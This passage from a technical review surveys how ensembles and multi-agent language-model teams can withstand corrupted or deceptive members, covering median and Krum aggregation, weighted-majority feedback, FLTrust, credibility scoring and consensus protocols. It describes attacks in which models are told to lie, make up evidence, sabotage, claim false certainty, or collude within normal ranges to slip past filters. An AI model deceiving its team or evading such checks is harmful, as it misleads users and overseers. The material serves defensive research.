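| Geometric median | 79.7 | 73.7 | 23.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.6 | 65.0 | 24.5 |
| Learned combiner | 80.8 | 77.7 | 38.6 |

With no corrupted members, the coordinate-wise median lowered accuracy by about 4 points when the members differed moderately and 13 points when they differed a lot. It also gave no protection against the worst attack, in which the corrupted members tuned their outputs to the combiner. Against a cruder attack, in which each corrupted member reversed its prediction, the plain mean scored 75.6% and the median 55.1%. Fewer than a quarter of the members were corrupted, so a limit of one half is a poor guide to how such a system will perform.

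The learned combiner did best under the worst attack and lost almost no accuracy when no component was corrupted. It is a small neural network that ignores the order of the reports and has a trimmed mean built in. Dhasade and colleagues trained it on labelled examples and simulated attacks, which gave it outside evidence of what right answers look like. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues draw a similar distinction among defences used during training. Statistical rules need a sound majority, and distance-based rules catch only reports that look abnormal. Checks of actual performance are more reliable but need clean data.

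### The specialist as an outlier

The median does badly when members are very different because it discards outliers, and specialists' estimates are often outliers. Suppose seven members estimate the probability that ibuprofen is dangerous together with warfarin. Five general-purpose members give 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, and two medical members give 0.95 and 0.97. The median is 0.42, as is the trimmed mean after dropping the two highest and two lowest values. Krum also returns one of the five lower values. The plain mean is 0.56. If the system issues a warning above 0.5, only the plain mean triggers the warning the user needs.

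These reports have the same pattern as the doses at the start, with five close together and two far away. The two outlying doses were false, but the two outlying reports come from the only members with the correct answer. It is impossible to distinguish the two cases using the numbers alone.

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, make the same point about teams of language models, where an honest specialist can be the outlier because it has seen evidence the others haven't. In their experiments, each specialist reads part of the evidence for a question, then passes its model's internal state and a short visible statement to a coordinator, which answers the question. In a diagnostic test on 21 questions that the team had answered correctly, removing an essential specialist changed 10 of the answers. A combiner that discarded the same specialist as an outlier would probably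 do similar damage.

Distance is an even weaker guide for pools that return text. Text has no median, but an operator could embed the answers and apply Krum, since Krum needs only distances and returns one of the submitted answers unchanged. However, a true and a false answer about warfarin may well have similar embeddings, and a correct answer that raises an unexpected point may lie far from the rest.

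### Lies that stay within the normal range

An attacker who knows how the combiner works has no reason to make a corrupted participant report an extreme value such as 1,000. *Fall of Empires* (2019) showed how much harm moderate false reports can do in training. Suppose the sound gradients for one parameter are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two corrupted participants report −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which a sound participant sent, but its sign is opposite to that of the sound mean, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

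Krum is vulnerable to a subtler version of the attack, in which all the corrupted members send the same report, a small step in the direction opposite to the sound average. Because these reports are at zero distance from each other, their scores are lower, and Krum picks the report with the lowest score. If the sound reports are spread out, a corrupted one can win. For example, suppose five sound members report 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16, with a mean of 10, and two corrupted members both report 6. With three neighbours each, the corrupted reports score 8 and the best sound report scores 12, so Krum returns 6. The median and the trimmed mean both return 8, and the plain mean returns 8.9, which is the closest to 10.

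No outlier test would flag a 6 among those reports. The colluding members succeed because the sound reports vary so widely. If the sound reports lay between 9.5 and 10.3, as in the dosing example, two colluding members could not move the median outside that range. Specialisation therefore makes sound members look suspicious and widens the range in which false reports look normal.

Brito and Baquero found the same weakness in the internal states that their specialists pass on. A check on the size of the numbers caught crude tampering, but an attack that kept the size normal went undetected and cut the share of exactly correct answers from 32.3% to 7.7%. On a second set of questions, the check rejected none of 100 altered states. A filter trained to recognise tampering did worse than discarding states at random when the attacker took the filter into account. Cryptographic authentication did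 better, accepting all 774 unaltered states and rejecting all 295 altered in transit. But it only shows that a state arrived as it was sent, so a corrupted specialist can still authenticate a false state that it produces itself.

Small deviations can add up over thousands of rounds of training, but when a pool answers separate questions, a small deviation matters only if it changes a decision. Colluders would therefore do best to concentrate on decisions that are close.

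An operator can ease the conflict between robustness and specialisation by combining reports only from members with the relevant specialism. If the selector first picks the ten medical members and the combiner takes the median of their reports, the other 90 members cannot outvote them, and a medical opinion is no longer an outlier. The median then tolerates false reports from close to half of the ten. Selecting first does not raise the number of corrupted members the system can tolerate above the limit set by *f* < *p*(*n* − *f*), because corrupted members must still be fewer than the sound specialists.

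Letting members abstain would have much the same effect, provided that sound members can tell when they don't know the answer. Liars won't abstain, so if a system consults five members about warfarin and three abstain, the combiner may be left with one specialist and one liar who contradict each other. It can then do no better than chance unless it has other evidence about which to trust.

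## Using feedback to survive a corrupted majority

When a specialist and a corrupted member contradict each other, the system can often find out later which was right. A forecast can be compared with the outcome, a program can be tested, and a pharmacist can look up a drug interaction. A system that tracks which members were wrong can do well even if only a tiny minority are sound, because the limit of one half applies only to rules that use the members' reports alone.

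### The weighted majority algorithm

The standard method comes from Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. With the penalty set at one half, it works like this:

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and return the answer with the largest total.
3. After learning the truth, halve the weight of every member that was wrong.
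4. Keep the new weights for the next question.

Suppose 99 members of a pool of 100 always give the same false answer, one member is always right, and each wrong answer halves a member's weight. The corrupted members win the first vote by 99 to 1. After seven wrong answers, their combined weight is 0.77, less than the reliable member's 1, so the system is right from then on.

Smarter liars would take turns, with just enough of them lying each time to win the vote. A short proof in Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, covers every such strategy. Let the pool have *N* members, *g* of which make at most *m* mistakes each, and let *M* be the number of mistakes the system makes. The total weight starts at *N*. Whenever the system is wrong, at least half of the weight was behind wrong answers, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes, the total is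 at most *N*(3/4)ᴹ. The *g* good members still have a weight of at least 1/2ᵐ each, so

$$\frac{g}{2^m} \le N\left(\frac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le \frac{m+\log_2(N/g)}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\left(m+\log_2\frac{N}{g}\right).$$

(Charikar proves the case *g* = 1, and the version for a group of good members is Littlestone and Warmuth's. The argument also works with more than two options, because a wrong answer that wins has at least as much weight as the right one.)

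The corrupted members affect only the logarithm. The table shows how many mistakes they can add over the system's whole lifetime.

| Corrupted share of the pool | Extra mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 99% | 16 |
| 99.9% | 24 |
| 99.9999% | 48 |

Over 10,000 questions, 16 mistakes lower accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. So if the sound members rarely err, the long-run degradation curve is nearly flat until almost none of them are left. A perfect selector would produce a similar curve, but here nobody has to know in advance which members are sound.

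The factor of 2.41 in front of *m* is a bigger problem. If the good members are wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, the bound allows about 498 mistakes, which on yes-or-no questions is no better than tossing a coin. A randomised version improves on this. The system draws one member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and returns that member's answer. It then multiplies the weight of every wrong member by *β*, a number between 0 and 1. The expected number of mistakes is at most

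$$\frac{m\ln(1/\beta)+\ln(N/g)}{1-\beta}.$$

With *β* = 0.75 and a pool that is 99% corrupted, the bound is 249 mistakes in the same example. With *β* = 0.98 over 100,000 questions, the bound is an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 20% for the good members. A gentler penalty follows the good members more closely in the long run, but it takes longer to reduce the bad members' influence, so their part of the bound rises from 18 mistakes to 230.

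### What the feedback has to provide

The algorithm assumes that the system learns the correct answer after every question. If the operator can check only one question in 100, chosen at random, the expected number of mistakes for a 99% corrupted pool rises from 16 to about 1,600. The randomised version requires fewer model calls, since it needs every member's answer only on the questions that the operator checks. But if colluding members all receive the same question, they can guess that it is a check and answer it honestly.

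The bound also assumes that some members are good across the whole stream of questions. Suppose one member is right on the first 1,000 questions and then breaks, while another is wrong on the first 1,000 and right afterwards. By then the second member has so little weight that the system follows the broken one for roughly 1,000 more questions. Littlestone and Warmuth fix this by not cutting a member's weight any further once it falls below a small share of the total. In a pool of 100 members with that cutoff at 0.1%, each change of best member adds at most about 34 mistakes, plus about three for every mistake the new best member makes. If a provider silently updates a leading model and breaks it, the damage is therefore limited as long as another good member is available.

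### Judging specialists on their own questions

Weighted majority gives specialists too little weight if they have to answer every question. Suppose a medical specialist is always right about medicine and guesses on other yes-or-no questions. If ten of 1,000 questions are medical, it is wrong about 495 times, while a generalist that is right 70% of the time is wrong 300 times. If each mistake halves a member's weight, the generalist ends up with about 2¹⁹⁵ times the specialist's weight, and the specialist has almost no influence even on a question about warfarin.

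The solution is to let members "sleep", meaning abstain, and to judge them only on the questions they answer. In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), the goal is to do as well as each expert on the steps that the expert chose. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines the system's regret towards member *i* accordingly, as

$$R_i = \sum_t a_{t,i}\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t,i}),$$

where *a*ₜ,ᵢ is 1 if the member answers question *t* and 0 if it sleeps, *ℓ*ₜ is the system's loss on that question, and *ℓ*ₜ,ᵢ is the member's.

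*MetaCURL* (2024) explains that a standard algorithm is enough if the system assigns each sleeping member the weighted average of the awake members' predictions. That average is the system's own prediction, so the sleeping member's loss equals the system's. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses this rule to combine temperature forecasts.

Judging members by subject also limits the damage when six colluders outvote the four sound members in one subject. With separate weights for that subject, the system makes at most about three mistakes there (2.41 × log₂(10/4)), plus 2.41 for each mistake the sound members make.

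The drawback is that the system has to learn each subject separately. If nine in ten members are corrupted in each of 100 subjects, the system can make up to eight mistakes per subject, or 800 in total. It could take most of a year to correct its answers in a subject that comes up once a month. If no uncorrupted member is active for a question, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Scoring updates with a little clean data

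In distributed training, the server doesn't have to wait for the consequences of an update, because it can try the update on clean data first. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score a proposed update *u* to a model with parameters *x* by

$$\text{Score}(u) = L(x) - L(x-\gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2,$$

where *L* is the loss on a few clean examples, *γ* is the step size and *ρ* sets a small penalty for large updates. The first two terms measure how much the update would reduce the loss. The server discards the *b* updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws the clean examples only after the updates arrive, so corrupted participants can't tailor their updates to them.

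Zeno needs only one sound participant if *b* is at least the number of corrupted ones. A false update then survives only if it scores at least as well as some sound update, in which case it does little harm. In tests with 20 participants and four clean images per round, training went better with Zeno than with the mean, the median or Krum when corrupted participants outnumbered sound ones. Zeno can't replace lost information, though, so the noise term in its guarantee is eight times as large with one sound participant out of 20 as with eight.

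Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use clean data differently. Their server trains on about 100 clean examples to produce its own update *g*₀, and then compares the direction of each participant's update *g*ᵢ with it. The trust score *T*ᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

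$$g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad T_i = \max\bigl(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\bigr).$$

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, when 20 of 100 participants are hostile.

| Combining rule | No attack | Attack aimed at the trimmed mean and median | Attack aimed at FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16% | 81% | 90% |
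| Krum | 54% | 51% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 69% |
| Median | 25% | 75% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 20% |

On handwritten digits, FLTrust's error rate was still 4% when 60% of the participants were hostile and colluding, the same as plain averaging without an attack. The clean examples alone could not have achieved this, and most of the knowledge came from participants that the server had no reason to trust beforehand. On a version of the task in which participants held different mixtures of digits, a model trained only on the clean examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

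The clean examples have to roughly resemble the data for the whole task. If they include no medicine, a medical specialist's update may point in a very different direction from the server's own update and get a trust score near zero. The server then mostly ignores the specialist's update, much as it would under the median.

### A short list and a trusted check

Sometimes the operator has no record of past answers and can make only a few checks. If half the members output a dose of 10 and the other half output 1,000, the combiner can return both. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning. When only a share *α* of the data is genuine, the method returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. It works because false data that resemble the genuine data do little harm, while false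 data that look very different form separate clusters. The operator can then use a small verified sample to pick the right candidate, and the sample's size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length.

The idea is easy to apply to separate answers. Suppose at least a tenth of the members are sound and agree on the right answer. At most ten answers can each get a tenth of the votes, so a list of all answers that do will include the right one and have no more than ten entries. If the answers are computer programs, the operator can run them all. This works from the first question, even if 90% of the pool is colluding.

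For numerical estimates, a short list is also an imprecise one. Earlier methods returned about 1/*α* candidates, and the best of them could be off by an amount that grows as *α* shrinks. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that any error *ε* is achievable with a list of length

$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

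and that no method can do much better. They assume that the genuine data follow a normal distribution with a known spread. The length doesn't depend on how many quantities are being estimated at once. Choosing from the list takes a number of trusted data points proportional to log *L*/*ε*², so halving the error requires about 16 times as many.

Uncorrupted contributors don't have to be perfect either. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves guarantees for a simple kind of classifier when most crowd workers are adversarial and the rest make random mistakes.

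### Credibility scores for teams of language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, apply feedback to teams of language models. Every member's credibility *C*ᵢ starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, a judge, GPT-4o mini, gives the team's final answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1. The system then estimates each member's contribution *c*ᵢ. It can do so by measuring how the reward changes when it adds the member's answer to different subsets of the others, or by having the judge read the team's discussion. The new score is

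$$C_i \leftarrow C_i\,(1+\eta\,c_i\,r),$$

where *η* sets the speed of learning. A coordinating model sees these scores when it writes the next answer. Unlike weighted majority, this method grades the team and then divides the credit or blame, so a sound member can lose credibility for a mistake that others caused.

In the main tests, three of the five team members had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On grade-school mathematics, using the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for a team of Qwen2.5 models and from 23% to 43% for a team of smaller Llama 3.2 models. In one of the other settings, using them lowered accuracy by seven points.

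Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to four out of five, using multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics and statistics. With credibility scores, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of 31%, which is low given that guessing among four options would give 25%. Without scores, it never exceeded 24%. On grade-school mathematics, a simple majority vote beat the credibility scores despite the hostile majority, possibly partly because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion. This made them much milder than the adversaries in the theorems.

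### Members that earn trust and then lie

A more patient adversary would build up a good record and lie only when it matters. The weighted majority bound still applies, because it holds for any sequence of answers. If 99 hostile members and one sound member all answer 1,000 questions correctly, every weight is still 1 when the lying starts, and the liars win seven votes, the same number as if they had lied from the beginning.

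An attacker gains from good behaviour only if sound members make mistakes in the meantime. If the sound member is wrong on 200 of those questions and the hostile ones never are, the hostile members can win about 207 votes before the sound member's weight catches up. The system then makes only slightly more errors in total than the sound member, but the attacker has chosen which questions it gets wrong, and a week of false answers about warfarin could do more harm than a year of scattered errors. Setting the floor on weights at 0.1% of the total reduces the hostile members' wins from about 207 votes to about 11, provided the sound member makes no further mistakes.

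*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) works out how much an adaptive liar can gain in a system that averages two members' predictions according to their weights. One member is honest and right with probability *μ*, and the other is hostile and knows the truth. The loss is the weight behind the wrong answer. If the hostile member has to fix its plan in advance, lying every time is close to optimal, and the long-run loss is 1 − *μ*, the same as for the honest member alone. A hostile member that doesn't know the truth can do no better than guess at random.

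An adaptive liar can do more damage. It lies until it loses weight, tells the truth until a mistake by the honest member restores that weight, and then lies again. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that this raises the long-run loss above 1 − *μ* if the penalty for mistakes is fixed, though never above 1 − *μ*². For *μ* = 0.8, equal starting weights and a penalty of one half, this strategy produces a loss of about 22.7%, compared with 20% for the honest member alone and an upper limit of 36%.

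Their remedy is a penalty that shrinks over time. A wrong member loses 21% of its weight at question 100 and only 2.3% at question 10,000, which brings the long-run loss back to 1 − *μ*. But such small penalties make the system slow to react when a trusted member suddenly changes, so an operator has to weigh the long-run average against the speed of response.

### Fresh identities

A corrupted member that has lost its weight can register again under a new name. If newcomers start with a weight of 1, it then far outweighs a sound member with 20 past mistakes, whose weight is about one millionth.

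Littlestone and Warmuth's version for an endless pool suggests a better rule, which gives the *i*th member a starting weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These weights never total more than 1, however many members join, and everyone after the 100th shares less than 1% of the total. The operator would also have to treat newcomers as inactive until they joined, so that they start with a share of the current total. An attacker could then register a million identities and gain very little. The rule also puts honest latecomers at a disadvantage. The 10,000th member starts with about one hundred-millionth of the weight, so the system may make some 66 mistakes before following that member, even one that is flawless.

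Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network of models that rank each other's answers, where newcomers must first pass test questions in the subjects they claim to know. The computing cost of the tests makes new identities expensive. After that, a member's reputation *R* follows its accuracy *A*:

$$R_{t+1} = \alpha R_t + (1-\alpha)A_t.$$

Such an average reduces bad members' influence much less than repeated halving does. If 99 members are right half the time, their reputations settle around 0.5, and together they outweigh one perfect member by almost 50 to 1. The reputations in *Fortytwo* also depend partly on agreement with the consensus. This agreement isn't outside evidence, because a corrupted majority can produce the consensus and then raise its own reputations by agreeing with it.

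### When the judge is wrong

Random errors by the judge mostly slow learning. If the judge marks 10% of answers incorrectly, a constant liar still loses weight on 90% of questions and a perfect member on only 10%, so the perfect member takes about a quarter longer to get ahead. At a 50% error rate the marks carry no information, and above that they favor the liars.

Systematic errors are worse. A judge that scores a popular misconception as correct will promote the members that repeat it, and an attacker who controls the judge can steer the system without corrupting any members.

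When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 as judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to code that didn't work. Teams using its scores solved 12% or 16% of a sample of 50 problems, depending on how the members communicated, while a single model had solved 32% before any discussion. A stronger judge might fix this, but the researchers point out that it might then be better to give the judge the task directly. Feedback is most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The judge in the programming test had a set of test functions for each problem, and running them would have been more reliable than having a language model score the code.

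## When models read one another's answers

In the experiments with credibility scores, adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion. Sound members can also switch to a wrong answer. A member adds at most one false vote if it answers alone, but it can also change the other members' votes if they read its answer.

Suppose four sound models and one corrupted model vote on a yes-or-no question. Each sound model is right 80% of the time, and the corrupted model always votes for the wrong answer. If they vote independently, at least three of the four sound models must be right for the correct answer to win, which happens 82% of the time. If the sound models first read the corrupted model's argument, and each one that would have been right has a 25% chance of switching to the wrong answer, its accuracy falls to 60%. The correct answer then wins only 48% of the time, although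 the corrupted fraction is still one in five.

This calculation treats the sound members' mistakes as independent. In practice they all read the same text, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead the others on the same question, producing the correlated errors that limit voting. Designers accept the risk because a member with a good argument can also correct the rest, which can't happen when members vote separately.

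### Debate, layers and leaders

In a debate, each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds. The system then takes a vote or uses another model as a judge.

A mixture of agents arranges the members in layers. (Despite the similar name, it is not a mixture of experts.) Members of the first layer answer the question separately. Each member of the next layer receives the question together with all of those answers and writes a new one. The last layer is a single model, the aggregator, which writes the final answer. If *x*₁ is the user's question and **y**ᵢ the set of answers from layer *i*, each member of the next layer receives

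$$x_{i+1} = x_1 \oplus \mathbf{y}_i,$$

where ⊕ means joining the texts.

In a leader-led team, the members exchange messages with one central member, which collects their work and has the greatest influence on the result.

### One deceptive member in a layered team

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a mixture of agents with three models in each of the first two layers and Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator. The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a system's answers to 805 questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. After an adjustment for length, Llama 3.1 70B alone won 38.1% of the comparisons and the mixture won 49.2%. The researchers then instructed one second-layer model, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to argue against the answers it received and to make up evidence if that helped. The mixture's win rate fell to 37.9%,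 so one deceptive model in seven eliminated its entire advantage over Llama 3.1 70B alone.

With a different line-up, the win rate fell from 48.3% with no deceptive members in the second layer to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three. There was no plateau, and the third deceptive member did the most damage because it left the aggregator with no honest answer to read.

This gets much worse when the aggregator can't check what it reads. In one reading test, the aggregator had to answer multiple-choice questions about a long passage it could not see. Each of the other members saw a different excerpt, and the truthful ones also had the correct answer in their instructions. With Mixtral 8x22B as the aggregator, accuracy was 92.8% when every member was truthful, 44.3% when one second-layer member lied, and 37.9% when the aggregator had no help. Removing the liar's message raised accuracy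 by 45 points even though its excerpt was lost too, so losing a member did far less harm than keeping one that lied.

The liars' position also mattered. In a version where all six models saw the whole passage, three liars in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23%, but three in the second layer reduced it only to 64%. Liars in the second layer had read three truthful answers first, which made their arguments less effective. When the researchers hid those answers from them, liars closer to the aggregator were more effective.

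Wolf and colleagues tried a defence that embeds the three answers sent to the aggregator, sorts them into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. With one deceptive model, this raised accuracy on the reading test from 44% to 82% and the AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 50.2%. Another defence runs the aggregator on different subsets of the answers and takes a majority vote, but it raised reading accuracy only to 61%. This may be because four of the seven non-empty subsets of three answers contain the false one.

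The filter works only if the false answer is the one that differs from the others. If two of the three answers are false and similar, it would probably discard the true one. It could also discard a specialist model's correct answer if that answer differs from those of two generalist models, just as taking the median discards an outlying number even when it is correct.

### Faults in teams of different shapes

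Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six team designs on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. They made one member faulty at a time, by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by about 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, where a judge or critic weighs the others' work. It fell by 10.5 points in flat teams, where members exchange messages as equals, and by 23.7 points in linear teams, where each member passes its work to the next.

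Some of this gap probably comes from redundancy. In the linear teams, the faulty member wrote the code, and the members after it could only test or review the result. In the hierarchical debate design, the faulty member was one of two debaters working on the same question, so the judge also received an answer from a sound debater. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. One of the two linear designs and one of the two flat designs ran only on programming, while both hierarchical designs ran on all four tasks. Faults lowered scores by an average of 22.6 points in programming, compared with 4.7 in translation.

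In two of the more vulnerable teams, Huang and colleagues told members to challenge each other's messages and added an inspector to correct the messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

The study first appeared in 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It did not test a faulty judge or critic, which later work shows is an important omission.

### One stubborn member among agreeable ones

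Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model these teams with equations that social scientists use to describe how people influence each other's opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, member *i*'s belief in a given answer changes from one round to the next according to

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

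Here *s*ᵢ is the member's starting belief and *γ*ᵢ is how firmly it holds on to that belief. *α*ᵢ is the weight it gives to its current belief compared with other members' beliefs, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to member *j*.

Suppose seven members debate as equals. Six start out certain of the right answer but have no lasting attachment to it (*γ* = 0). In each round they keep half of their current belief and take the other half from the average of the other six members. The seventh is certain of a false answer and never changes its belief. The six then lose one twelfth of their remaining belief in the right answer every round. That belief falls to 77% after three rounds and just below 50% after eight, and eventually approaches zero. The decline is slower in a larger team that splits its attention equally. Ending the debate early limits the damage but leaves less time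 for sound members to correct each other.

If sound members stay partly attached to their starting beliefs, the team settles somewhere in between. The result depends on

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha},$$

the weight that a sound member's final belief gives to the others instead of to its own starting belief. Abedini and colleagues derive how much of the team's average final belief comes from the stubborn member. The table applies their formulas to a team of seven whose members divide their attention equally.

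| Position of the stubborn member | Its share at *ψ* = 0.5 | Its share at *ψ* = 0.8 | Its share passes one half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 57% | 83% | *ψ* = 0.42 |
| Equal in a flat team | 27% | 49% | *ψ* = 0.81 |
| Subordinate to a leader | 20% | 35% | *ψ* = 0.90 |

A team with a leader is thus the safest of these arrangements if a subordinate is corrupted and the most dangerous if the leader is. The result for a corrupted subordinate agrees with Huang and colleagues' ranking of hierarchical and flat teams. Adding sound members reduces a stubborn subordinate's share towards zero, provided the subordinate doesn't attract disproportionate attention, but a stubborn leader's share never falls below *ψ*, however large the team. Beliefs change gradually in this model, but a team that has to choose one answer switches abruptly when the average belief crosses one half.

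### Compromise weakens experts and saboteurs alike

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found a case in which one determined liar did little harm to a team, although the results so far suggest that such a liar is a serious threat. They had teams of language models discuss problems such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. In one test, they gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the final rankings hardly got worse.

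Experts had too little influence as well. When one member of a team of four had expert information, the team's error on three tasks was 59% to 82% larger than the expert's, even though the researchers had told the others who the expert was. The other members tended to propose a position between the expert's and their own. The gap between team and expert grew as team size increased from two to eight.

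Pappu and colleagues suggest that the same tendency to compromise explains both results, but they haven't shown that it does. Simple averaging would limit the influence of experts and saboteurs alike. If three members rank an item eighth and an expert correctly ranks it fourth, the average is seventh. If a saboteur ranks it twelfth instead, the average is ninth. In both cases the fourth member moves the team a quarter of the way towards its own position.

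Unlike a multiple-choice question, a ranking allows such compromises. The other members in the sabotage test could also evaluate the items directly, whereas the aggregator in the reading test had no access to the passage. These differences may explain why a single deceptive model did so much more damage in the reading test.

On five standard benchmarks, teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below what a perfect selector would have achieved with the same models. Against the easier standard of the best single model, they were within two percentage points on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on the fifth.

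### Trusting the most confident member

If a team knew whom to trust, it could give an expert's answers more weight than a saboteur's. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight each answer by the member's confidence, using a method called CP-WBFT. They report that it works with six malicious members out of seven, far beyond the one-third limit for classical agreement protocols.

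These malicious members were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In the pilot experiment, six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo worked alongside one GPT-4o mini. Before any exchange, the seven members' average accuracy on grade-school mathematics was between 63% and 71%, depending on the run. Even if GPT-4o mini was always right, the six weaker copies must have been right between 57% and 67% of the time. A team can cope with six mediocre members much more easily than with six that deliberately give wrong answers.

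Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. A system with a true accuracy of 74% would get all ten right about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score is weak evidence.

CP-WBFT comes in two versions. In one, each member gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Members adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the team returns the answer with the highest average confidence among the members who chose it. On mathematics, where 59% to 70% of the initial answers were right, the team got 90% to 100% of the questions right. On a safety task, where 17% to 31% of the initial answers were right, it got only 20% to 40% right.

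The other version estimates confidence from a model's internal activations, using a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers. This test was harder because only one of the seven members was right at the start, but the team still answered all ten questions in each task correctly. The activations evidently contain information about mistakes, but reading them requires access to every model's internals. The experiment also included no models that lied on purpose, and their activations may differ from those of models that are honestly mistaken.

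The strong model's position in the network also mattered, as the opinion model predicts. In mathematics, when members stated their confidence, all seven ended up with the right answer if the strong model was at the centre, compared with an average of 69% of members if a weaker model was there.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that an adversary can claim to be certain. A false answer with a stated confidence of 1.0 beats any answer whose supporters average less than that, no matter how many supporters there are. With stated confidence, this combiner therefore has a breakdown point of zero, like the plain mean.

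They tested this with four strong members, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. When every member could read every other member's answers, the strong members' accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17%. Using more capable models didn't prevent this. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved every one of a set of competition mathematics problems on their own, but only 10% after using CP-WBFT with three adversaries.

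Lee and colleagues propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which nobody's own claim of confidence counts:

1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores those itself.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer using the remaining ones, and the process repeats from step 2.

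*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours a member may have. The network also needs enough connections for information to keep spreading after these discards. The exact condition is that, for any two separate groups, at least one member has *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group.

With this method, the strong members' accuracy on the commonsense questions fell from 83% to 82%, and GPT-5.6 Sol still got 93% of the competition problems right. The method requires one initial model call per member and two more per member in each round, or 91 calls per question for seven members and six rounds.

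The comparison favours the new method, because the attack relied on false confidence, which Self-Anchored Consensus ignores. Unlike the liars in the mixture of agents, the adversaries reused a weak model's wrong answers and did not adapt their arguments to persuade. The method also depends on members' ability to grade answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident member may discard its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. A poor judge undermines credibility scores in much the same way.

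### How a small shift can cross a threshold

An operator may want to predict how a team of models would react to adversaries before any appear. Magistrali and Shani (2026) did this in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* for 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B that screen security alerts. The models meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. Each model remembers its last five encounters and is told that it is rewarded for making the same choice as its partner. Adversaries always dismiss the alert.

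The researchers first ran the group without adversaries and measured *g*(*d*), the average probability that a model dismisses an alert when it remembers *d* dismissals by its partners. Suppose honest members dismiss with probability *m*, and *k* of the *N* members are adversaries. A random partner then dismisses with probability

$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)m+k}{N}.$$

Treating the five memories as independent, the honest members' next decisions have a dismissal probability of

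$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^{\,d}(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d).$$

The forecast is the value of *m* at which *F*(*m*) = *m*, so that the group's behaviour reproduces itself.

The forecasts were 59.9% for two adversaries, 65.4% for four and 68.0% for five, and the measured values were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. Each forecast was within one point, but the measured values vary so little that a constant guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' target of an error below five points.

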